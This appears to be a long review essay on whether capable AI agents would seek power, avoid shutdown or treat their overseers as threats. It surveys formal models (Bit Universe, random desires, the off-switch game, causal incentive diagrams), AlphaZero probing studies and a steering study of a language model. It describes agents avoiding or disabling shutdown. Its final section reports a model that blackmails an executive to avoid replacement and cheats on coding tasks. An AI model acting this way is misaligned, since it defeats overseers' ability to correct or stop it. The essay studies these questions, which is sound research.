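In their "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent values its own region, which contains two 0s, and is indifferent to a second region, which contains two 1s. Using only its own bits, it can burn one 0 to flip the other, which leaves it with one 1. If it burns both bits in the second region instead, it can flip both of its own and have two 1s, so it burns them. It would still do so if it valued each 1 in the second region at 0.4, because it would gain 1 and lose 0.8. If it valued them at 0.6 each, it would leave them alone, because it would lose 1.2.

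But an agent that values a region doesn't necessarily leave it as it was. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an optimal agent with any positive concern for a region will leave at most one 0 in it and turn the rest into 1s or burn them. Inhabitants who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that humans would be in a similar position, because human preferences are complicated and an agent's goal is unlikely to match them.

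Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reply to those who expect a superintelligence to ignore the Earth because space has so much more energy. That view holds only if stripping the Earth as well would use more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, given that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day.

Thorstad finds the theorems unsurprising, since he himself cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. It still has to be shown that a machine would care so little about people. In the model, someone chooses the weight of each region, so designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This is a fair reply to the case of indifference, but it helps less with the other problem in the Bit Universe, because a large weight on the wrong feature of a region can still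 ruin it for the people who live there. Thorstad answers, correctly, that the theorems do nothing to show that machines would get human preferences wrong.

The model also barely covers resistance. By definition, a cheap lunch returns at least the resources spent on it, so a region whose inhabitants fight back offers one only if the agent can overcome them and still recover what it spends. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model covers other agents only if the first agent can already predict how its actions will turn out in the regions those agents occupy. They prove that an agent has reason to take resources when doing so uses up few enough of its own. The inhabitants may die as a result, but the agent's reason would be the resources rather than any threat they posed.

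### Agents with random desires

Gallow takes orthogonality literally. He reasons that if we can't infer anything about what an agent wants from its intelligence, we should treat its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He gives every possible history of the world a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. He assumes that every history has the same expected number, that each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that knowing some of the numbers doesn't help predict the rest. The histories include the agent's own actions, so it may care about those as well as their results.

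He then asks how likely the agent is to choose a given act from *n* options, and counts the act as convergent if the probability is greater than 1/*n*. This is a generous standard, since with ten options, an act that the agent would choose 11 per cent of the time passes.

Between any two acts, random desires favour neither. Whatever the acts are, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts a difference appears, because an act's expected utility is an average over the histories it might lead to. If the numbers all come from the same normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

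σ × √(P(*W₁*)² + P(*W₂*)² + …)

where P(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to history *W*. An act that is certain to lead to one history has a spread of σ. With two equally likely histories the spread falls to 0.71σ, and with a hundred it is only 0.1σ. When several runners have the same average time, the most erratic is likeliest to finish first, and also likeliest to finish last. For the same reason, the act with the widest spread is the likeliest to be best, and that is the one which leaves least to chance. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

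He finds a second bias, towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will get whichever it now prefers of "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*"; if it changes them, it will get "change and get *a*". Its present desires give these three outcomes random values, and the better of the first two is more likely than not to beat the third, so the agent will probably keep its desires. If all the values come from the same distribution, the chance is two in three, as it was for the room with two states.

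The same reasoning produces a bias towards having more choices later. In another example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait for the next one. On the first day it compares one prize with the best of all those still to come, so it will probably wait. Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about keeping options open.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. An agent might, for example, have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, and Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, while many begin by playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play. He also finds no general bias towards gathering resources or improving one's own mind. Self-improvement might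 even leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer.

### Whether leaving less to chance favours removing other agents

People are hard to predict, so a bias towards predictable histories might seem to favour histories without people. A reader raised this point in the discussion beneath a draft of Gallow's paper that he put online in 2023, asking whether the bias would imply eliminating other agents.

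Gallow replied that a bias in his sense only raises an act's probability above 1/*n*, so even if the reader were right, the agent could still be very unlikely to take steps to eliminate others. In the paper, he gives the example that if asked to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

He also distinguished a predictable world after humans are gone from a predictable attempt to get rid of them. Both count, because the relevant measure is how predictable the whole of history is, given the choice. The plan may leave more to chance than doing nothing if it has to adapt to how people respond at each stage and people under attack are harder to predict than people left in peace. The bias he described towards more choices might also weigh against getting rid of people, because other deliberating agents tend to force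 decisions on an agent, and a world without them might contain fewer decisions.

Another commenter objected that other agents behave fairly predictably, like any other physical system that is more or less hard to control. The first reader agreed but still thought that fewer agents would tend to make the world easier to predict.

Under Gallow's formula, whether attacking people leaves less to chance than leaving them alone depends partly on how likely the attack is to succeed and how many histories peace could lead to. If peace leads to one of two equally likely histories, its spread is 0.71σ. If an attack has an even chance of quick success, followed by a single predictable history, and otherwise leads to one of ten equally likely wars, its spread is 0.52σ. The smaller spread means that attacking leaves more to chance. If the agent is strong enough to succeed 99 times in 100, the attack's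 spread rises to 0.99σ, and attacking leaves less to chance. Gallow's point about human resistance is therefore a good one for an agent roughly matched with its opponents, but it weakens as the agent becomes more capable. And if peace could lead to a hundred equally likely histories, even the weaker agent's attack would leave less to chance.

This bias does not make elimination probable. If attacking and leaving people alone are the only two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, regardless of how predictable each one is. With more options, the bias raises the probability of attacking, but that doesn't show that the agent will probably attack. An agent that eliminated others because of this bias would be acting on desires that happened to rank one of the more predictable histories highest, rather than responding to a threat.

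Gallow's other two biases are no more decisive. People might try to change an agent's desires or cut off its later choices, which would give it some reason to stop them. But the same people might also help it get what it wants, and he thinks which consideration is stronger depends on the particular decision.

### Models without the disputed actions

Another reader in the same discussion objected that none of Gallow's models includes actions like those on Bostrom's list. The reader argued that resources and technology are useful because they put an agent in a better position later, so a model of a single choice can't capture their value. The reader proposed a richer test, in which 1,000 numbers describe the world and an agent with a random utility function over the whole history acts for a million time steps. The agent can make small edits to the numbers directly, or first improve its technology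 and make larger edits from then on. The reader expected most such agents to improve their technology early.

Gallow answered that he had set out to prove things about every decision rather than a particular one, and that he didn't know what would happen in the proposed test. More plans might begin with a step that increases power, making that step more likely, but those plans might also be less predictable, making it less likely.

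The reader then clarified that Gallow had shown an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, whereas the question was whether the best of all the plans is likely to begin with "improve technology". It could be, just as someone who holds most of the tickets in a lottery is likely to win even though every ticket has the same chance. To rule out the effect of having more plans, the reader suggested giving the agent the same number of actions with or without the improvement, with edits of 0.01 before it and 0.1 after it.

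As the reader says, comparing complete plans doesn't settle which first step is best. But if both sides have the same number of plans and each plan leads to a different history for certain, Gallow's assumptions still give the reader no advantage. Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line. With its present tools it can move to −1 or +1, and with better ones it could move to −10 or +10 instead. If the agent's desires for these four places are independent draws from the same distribution, the best place is as likely to be near as far. But if its desire rises or falls steadily along the line, one of the far places is always best. So the case for better tools depends on whether the agent values similar outcomes similarly.

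Another commenter objected to Gallow's assumption of independence, arguing that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. This seems right for most ordinary goals. An agent that likes having 1,000 paperclips will probably like having 1,001. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources is therefore weak evidence that ordinary goals would produce none. It does show that orthogonality alone doesn't imply the drives on Bostrom's list, and that defenders of the list need some assumption about how goals are structured.

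### Goals that training has shaped

The same commenter argued that "most goals" means little without a way to weigh them, and that the only weighting that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces. Thorstad's complaint about relabelling supports this view. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the problem by considering only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of these. It proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

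The small case with three rewards shows why the original result might still hold after training. Suppose a robot learned its job in a warehouse where nobody ever switched it off. It learned about shelves and boxes, but nothing about the values of shutdown, state A and state B, which it now meets for the first time. All six assignments fit its training equally well, and in four of them the room is the better choice. If its trainers had included shutdown and given it a high reward, they would have ruled out many of the assignments that make the room the better choice.

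This partly answers Thorstad's objection, since it concerns agents that have been through a particular training process and predicts what they will do next. It still requires an assumption about which of the remaining goals training tends to produce. A system trained on human writing, for example, might enter the new situation with views about being switched off that its trainers never explicitly rewarded. According to Thorstad, both this paper and Turner and colleagues' paper establish that agents would keep their options open or avoid shutdown, but not that they would pursue power. The warehouse robot might avoid shutdown by rolling out of the operator's reach, and the count does not show that it is more likely to attack her.

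## What makes something a threat to an agent without fear

A warehouse robot that rolls away from its operator need not be afraid of her. To work out whether she is a threat to it, and how large a threat, we need only its goal and some probabilities. Something threatens an agent, relative to a goal, to the extent of

threat = *p* × L

where *p* is the probability that the thing interferes with the goal and L is the loss if it does. L is the utility the agent gets when left alone minus the utility it gets after the interference.

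The definition follows from expected utility. If an agent would get U when left alone but has a probability *p* of losing L, its expected utility is (1 − *p*) × U + *p* × (U − L), which simplifies to U − *p*L. There is a 10 per cent chance that the pi program's operator will switch it off, making it lose a night worth 1,000 units, so the threat she poses is 100 units. The program could rationally give up as many as 100 units for a guarantee that she won't press the switch.

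Neither factor refers to fear or hostility, so the same calculation applies to a flood. Suppose a flood has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the data centre tonight and would destroy an archive worth 50,000 units. It is a threat of 500 units, five times the threat from the operator, though it is much less likely.

### The operator, the weather program and the disk

The figure of 100 doesn't include the operator's other work. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each night that a disk fails, and that the program would then lose the whole night if she weren't there to replace the disk at once. The program's expected total is 900 units with her and 700 without her. She is a threat, but the program is still 200 units better off with her there. We therefore can't tell from the size of a threat whether an agent would gain from the threat's absence, let alone whether eliminating it would be the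 agent's best response.

The weather program can't operate the switch, but if there is a 50% chance that it will take half of the processors for the night, it is a threat of 0.5 × 500 = 250, more than twice the operator's figure. If the data centre's scheduler gave the weather program only the processors that the pi program left idle, it would still be a rival but not a threat.

The full disk fits the definition less well. Suppose the program loses 200 units because of it before someone adds another disk. The probability is 1, so the product is 200, but the loss is certain, and the program can only bear it or fix it. A nearly full disk with a 40 per cent chance of filling up before morning is a threat of 80.

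The loss can also be negative, which means the agent gains. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can fail when two sides disagree about how much harm one can do to the other, or how likely it is to do so. His example of a mistake about harm is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, which is his home. An operator who banished the pi program to an old machine in the basement might make the same mistake, if nobody else used that machine and the program got more processor time there than before.

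Jervis focused on what each side believes, and an agent can likewise act only on its own estimates. If the pi program put the chance of a shutdown at 40 per cent when it was really 10, it would treat the operator as a threat of 400.

### Capability and intent

Defence analysts use a similar formula. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as

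Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent.

Because Singer multiplied capability by intent, a perceived threat disappears if either falls to zero. Writing about disarmament, he proposed that states transfer their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. According to Greenhough, the Cold War threat ended instead because intent changed when the Soviet Union fell. She also notes that the formula closely resembles one from risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of an event by its impact.

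Capability corresponds roughly to the size of the loss and intent to its probability, but capability also affects the probability. An operator who has forgotten her password can't shut anything down, even if she wants to. Many dangers also involve no intent. A flood is not a threat under Singer's formula, and neither is a weather program that takes processors without representing the pi program. The formula could also mislead people judging a machine. The AI in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms has no hostile intent, so it would count as harmless. Replacing intent with the probability of interference for any reason avoids both mistakes.

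Some scholars deliberately leave intent out of their accounts of threat. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) reviews the realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' pursuit of power and security. Classical realists hold that one state threatens another in proportion to its advantage in military power. Stephen Walt thought power was only part of the explanation and added how near a state is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it appears. In Kenneth Organski's theory of power transitions, the states that start world wars are dissatisfied with the international order, which gives them a reason to overturn it, and powerful enough to do so.

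All of these factors can be evidence about *p* and L. An agent that couldn't estimate what others would do might reasonably judge them by their power alone. But this would work badly for the pi program, because the operator has complete power over it but uses it on only one night in ten.

An article on E-IR, a website about international relations, objects to treating leaders as processors of information, rational or otherwise, because this ignores what danger feels like to them at a given moment. That omission may well matter in a theory of presidents and generals, whose feelings can affect their decisions. The definition used here doesn't depend on how anyone perceives danger, since a program can lose its archive to a flood it had no information about. Whether the program would represent floods and operators as the same kind of thing is a separate question.

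### When an agent has a reason to control something

The pi program can influence what the operator does but not the rain. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a test for this difference using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects between three kinds of node: the agent's decision, the things it values, and everything else that matters to the problem.

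In the diagram for the pi program, the decision node is the program's plan for the night. An arrow runs from the plan to whether the operator presses the switch, and another from there to the number of digits computed by morning, which is what the program values. A third arrow runs directly from the plan to the digits, because the plan also determines how fast the program computes. Rain leads to a flood, and the flood affects the digits, but no arrow runs from the plan to the rain or the flood. The plan also affects how loudly the fans run, and the noise affects how well a neighbour sleeps, but no arrow runs from the neighbour's sleep to anything else.

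Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if controlling it is a means to what the agent values. To check this for a variable *X*, imagine that *X* alone responds as if the agent had made some other decision *d*, while everything else goes on as before. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U(*X_d*) ] ≠ E[ U ]

where U(*X_d*) is the agent's utility in the imagined case and U is its utility in the actual one. Take the case in which copying itself raises the chance of a shutdown from 10 to 20 per cent, so that the program does best to carry on as usual. If the operator reacted as though it had copied itself when it had in fact carried on, its expected utility would fall from 900 to 800. Her reaction matters to the program, and its decision affects her reaction.

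They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to something the agent values. The operator's switch lies on such a path. The flood is the larger threat, but it doesn't lie on such a path because the program can't affect it. The program might still have an incentive to keep a backup in another city, since its plan could create one and that would save digits.

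Requiring the path to start from the decision corrects an earlier definition based on the value of control, which is whether the agent would gain from being able to set a variable as it pleased. Under that definition, the pi program would have an interest in the rain. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised a 2019 definition of this kind for overstating an agent's incentives, because it counted events the agent could not feasibly bring about.

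The neighbour fails the test for a different reason. The program may ruin his sleep every night, but it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects by design, so an agent may still harm someone without having a control incentive.

A path also doesn't show that the agent will do anything. A diagram "allows" an incentive if some set of numbers would produce one, but the actual numbers may not. If the operator switches machines off on a fixed rota and ignores everything the program does, the plan has no effect on her decision, even though the diagram has an arrow from one to the other. The diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger either, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Even a strong incentive to influence the operator doesn't determine how the agent would try to do it.

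Everitt and colleagues use their test to redesign a system that recommends posts. If its reward is the number of clicks, a path runs from the posts, through the user's opinions, to the clicks. The system may then get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The redesigned system is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path, so changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward, though the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

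Designers could try something similar with the pi program by crediting it each night with the digits it would have computed if nobody had touched the switch. L would then be zero, and the operator would no longer be a threat. But the program would also have no reason to keep the switch working, and might let it break if repairs took processor time. Designers would like an agent that responds to the switch without trying to control it.

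### When the person at the switch is an asset

An agent might value having someone who can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose goal is to bring about whatever a particular human wants, although it is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

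Suppose that the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, and that she knows which it is:

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because she stops the robot only when stopping helps. She intervenes with probability 0.4, and the "loss" is −10 because she saves the robot from doing harm worth 10. By the definition she is a threat of −4, so her presence is worth 4 to the robot.

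Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never does worse by waiting if the human is rational, meaning that she allows an action exactly when it is good for her. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better than its other choices, even when it is nearly certain the action is good.

The result changes when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and that the human wrongly stops it 5 per cent of the time. Acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.5, so the human is now a threat in the sense that waiting for her lowers the expected value by 0.5. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of what the human wants does best to wait only if she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which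 would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Let *q* be the robot's probability that the action is good, at least one half, and let *e* be the chance that the human makes the wrong decision, whichever way the truth lies. If the stakes are +10 and −10, acting at once is worth 20*q* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*q* − 10*e*. Waiting is better when

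*e* < 1 − *q*,

that is, when she is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At *q* = 0.6, the robot should wait for anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which she errs mostly when little is at stake, so her mistakes cost less than a fixed error rate would suggest.

### What her decision tells the robot

The robot benefits from the switch because the human's decision to press it carries information. Suppose that lightning, rather than an informed human, turned the robot off 40 per cent of the time. The robot would lose power just as often, but waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 instead of 6. Compared with acting at once, the random interruptions lower the expected value by 0.8 and the information in her decisions raises it by 4.8, for a net gain of 4.

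Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula with the same two parts, for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[ π′ ] − |μ| × P(C)

Here Δ is the robot's gain from waiting rather than taking the better of its other two choices. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how quickly she becomes more likely to permit an action as its value to her rises. The subtracted term is a probability times a loss, which is the threat the switch would pose if she pressed it at random. The term before it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her.

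Unlike this robot, the pi program has a goal that doesn't depend on what the operator wants. Her wish to stop it is therefore no evidence about how many digits it should compute, and her switch is a threat much like lightning. Letting her shut it down could still serve its goal if she usually shut machines down just before a power surge that would have wiped the disks.

### Objections to the off-switch game

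*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in how uncertain a robot should be. A robot that is too sure of itself has less incentive to defer to a human it considers irrational, while one that is too unsure keeps waiting for permission and is of little use, so designers can't just make the robot doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The more actions it could choose from, the more value it lost when they gave it a stronger incentive to wait.

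The balance can also shift as the robot learns. Suppose that the human errs 5 per cent of the time, and that the robot's confidence in a proposed action rises from 60 to 97 per cent as it gets to know her tastes. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 3.5 more than acting at once. At 97 per cent, waiting is worth 9.2 and acting at once 9.4, so the human has become a threat that lowers the robot's expected payoff by 0.2, even though her error rate has not changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn the answer and then decide for itself.

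A threat of 0.2 is a weak reason to disable anything. In the game, bypassing the human carries no penalty, but if disconnecting the switch took effort that lowered the robot's payoff by 0.3, the robot would leave it alone. Like Turner and colleagues' model, the game doesn't distinguish one way of avoiding shutdown from another.

Even a perfectly rational human can become a threat if she and the robot have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where each sees only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the robot new incentives to disable its switch. Suppose a warning light comes on, and four out of five such warnings are genuine. If the human can see only the light, and acting with a fault would do as much harm as acting without one would do good, she is right to stop the robot. But the robot may have a sensor reading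 that proves this warning is false, and no way to show it to her. If it lets her decide, it loses the full value of the action, even though she has made no mistake and they both want the same thing.

These objections all concern a robot that treats a shutdown only as evidence about its task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a game in which the human's message to the robot also includes a shutdown instruction. The robot has four possible actions, including blocking its shutdown and causing it. The aim is a robot that does neither of these and works effectively when nobody is shutting it down. This rules out a robot that loses by being switched off, and also one that gains by it, which would have a reason to provoke the human into pressing the switch. The paper also requires that the human's preferences between tasks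 and her preferences about shutdown be independent of each other. For example, she could want the robot off for the night without thinking less of its work.

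## Whether an agent would represent threats as a category

The pi program could learn habits that protect its work without having a concept of threat. Many learning systems choose actions using a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow a given situation. If nights in a hot room have tended to end badly, the program's estimate for a hot room will be low, and it will favour actions that lead to a cooler one.

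Every danger produces a low estimate, but so do other things, so a low estimate does not distinguish threats from everything else. A slow machine that is certain to compute 700 units' worth of digits gets the same estimate, 700, as a fast machine that would compute 1,000 but has a 30 per cent chance of losing them all. Only the fast machine faces a threat, and a backup would help only there. The program could learn from experience to make backups on the fast machine, but that would be one more habit, and it might not help against a new kind of threat, such as a first court order.

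### Tests for a concept

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the activity of each layer is a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often look for a concept in the form of a direction, which is a set of weights that turns the activations *h₁*, *h₂* and so on into a single score:

*w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂* + …

If the score is high when there is danger and low when there is none, an observer can read danger from the network's activations, but the network itself may never use that information. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) therefore separates three standards of evidence. Association means only that an observer can read the concept from the activations. Necessity means that weakening particular parts of the network impairs the relevant behaviour more than weakening comparable parts does. Sufficiency means that adding the direction to the activations (called steering) changes behaviour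 in the expected way.

To test whether a concept in the pi program extends to new cases, researchers could find a direction in the program's activations that separates log-ins and hot rooms from quiet nights, then check whether activation along it rises when the program first encounters a court order. They could also add the direction to the activations on a quiet night. If the program then saved its digits and moved to another machine, although nothing was wrong, that would be good evidence that the direction represents "this may stop the count".

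### What a capable agent must model

A general argument for expecting capable agents to pass these tests is that an agent that reliably achieves its goals has to predict what will affect them, including anything that could stop it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the premise that such an agent has to predict, arguing that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal models because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of that premise.

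Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to *n* subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, then one can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, and

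|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the pi program must commit with its first move to one of two outcomes, and satisfies its goal if that outcome occurs. In one, the operator presses the switch on at most ten of the next hundred nights, and in the other, she presses it on more than ten. A competent agent commits to the more likely outcome. By changing the threshold and seeing where the agent's choice changes, one can work out roughly how often she presses the switch.

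Suppose the program handles goals of up to 101 subgoals with a failure rate of 0.1. If the true chance of a shutdown is 10 per cent, the estimate must be within about 4.5 percentage points of it. If the true chance of a flood is 1 per cent, the estimate can be off by about 1.5 points, which is more than the chance itself, so a program could meet the theorem's standard while behaving as though floods never happened. This gap is serious because a rare event can be the largest threat an agent faces, as the flood was when it endangered the archive.

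The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that makes the best choice for every next-step goal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. They also tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

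The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes everything and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues name full observation as a limitation, and a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that observe only part of their environment. The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other matters more here, because it rules out irreversible events. In such an environment, nobody can permanently delete the pi program, and the program can't permanently eliminate anyone else. The theorem therefore covers an operator who switches the machine off overnight, but not one who destroys it.

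Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent plans with such a model or what it knows. Their claim is still stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. They point out that the 1970 theorem shows only that a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and that the response can be the same for every state.

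The model also leaves out some facts about causes. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the operator logs in. To plan for any goal in this data centre, the program needs to know only how often the two events occur together. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs to know whether one causes the other only if it must also cope with changed environments, such as one where the alarm has been rewired. Without that knowledge, the program might silence the alarm to try to keep the operator out.

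A model of this kind also doesn't need a category of threats. It amounts to a long table giving the probability of each next state for each state and action. Whether a state is bad depends on the goal. Pressing the off switch, for example, defeats the goal of computing until morning but achieves the goal of having the machine off by midnight. An agent that can be given many goals could use the table to work out the dangers for each goal separately, without ever grouping them. A category would save effort in a world with too many states to list, because an agent that represented "this may stop what I am doing" could use one remedy, such as a backup, against dangers it had never met. That is a good reason to expect training to favour such a category in complicated environments, but it isn't part of the theorem.

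### Threats on a chessboard

Researchers can use chess to look for concepts of danger in a system that did not evolve and learned nothing from people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started with random play and learned from games against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search explores possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined the network without the search.

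McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as king safety, mobility and threats. They added 116 narrower concepts, including whether a player can capture the opponent's queen and whether there is a threat of checkmate. For each concept they trained probes, simple formulas that predict the concept from a layer's activations. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and the training penalised a probe for using many of them, so that the chess reasoning couldn't happen in the probe itself. They took positions from recorded human games and scored the probes on positions they hadn't used for training. As controls, they trained some probes on the board position alone, to see what the network's processing added, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

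The probes predicted the specific dangers with high accuracy. Accuracy for the threat of checkmate rose from layer to layer, and McGrath and colleagues infer that the network represents the opponent's possible next moves as well as its own. Accuracy for Stockfish's overall "threats" score was relatively low, peaking in an early layer and then falling sharply. This may be because the network uses the information and then discards it, or because later layers encode it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

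The low score is ambiguous because Stockfish's figure adds up many kinds of threat, using weights its programmers chose, and subtracts the opponent's threats from the player's own. AlphaZero might represent all of those threats but weigh them differently, or it might represent them separately and have no single category for them. The evidence that it represents particular dangers is therefore much better than the evidence that it groups them.

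Another probe's errors support the view that the network registers specific dangers. This probe predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, and McGrath and colleagues examined its largest errors. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead.

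Many of the concepts became readable at around 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also tested how well Stockfish's concepts predicted AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. The value of the pieces began to matter for this prediction at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who had not seen these measurements, studied sample games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was that the later one understood king safety better. The version at 128,000 steps seemed to him much better at telling which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrificed piece and survive the attack that followed.

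AlphaZero thus passes the test of association on positions from human games that were not used in its training. McGrath and colleagues did not establish that the concepts cause its moves, and they explain why this is hard. Suppose a queen can't move because it shields its king from check. Any change to the position that makes the queen safe would also change whether the king is in check. Researchers could alter the activations directly, but that might push the network into a state unlike any that arises in play, and its moves would then be poor evidence of how it normally plays.

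Later work looked instead for concepts that human players lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to choose complex positions, and extracted directions from its activity without human labels. It kept only concepts that were informative enough for another AI system to learn, and that a mathematical comparison of human games with AlphaZero's showed to be new. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied puzzles that illustrated the concepts, and learned to apply them. Their success may partly reflect the method, which searched only for simple directions and for plans that a single concept could explain.

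*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also attributes some of the difference to goals. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions assuming that both sides play perfectly, which people don't do. A player that assumes perfect replies has no reason to count a trap as a threat if only a tired opponent would fall into it, even though that trap is a real threat between humans.

### Fear, desperation and danger in language models

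A language model learns to predict human writing, which is full of threats and of people responding to them, so it very likely has some representation of danger. The more important questions are whether that representation influences the model's behavior and whether it covers dangers to the model's own task.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. To find a direction in the model's activations for each of 171 emotion words, they had it write 1,200 short stories per word, averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then tested the directions on text that did not name the emotion. In one message, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised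 the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers, even though the user was cheerful. The direction therefore responds to the meaning of a situation as well as to frightened language.

Steering the model along some of the directions also changed its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues used a test in which an earlier version of the model, acting as a company's email assistant, can blackmail the executive in charge of replacing it. It did so 22 per cent of the time without steering, and 72 per cent of the time when they added the "desperate" direction at 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations. The rate fell to zero when they subtracted "desperate" or added "calm" at the same strength. In programming tasks that the model could complete only by cheating, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time with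 "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent of the time with it strongly boosted. In one boosted example, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

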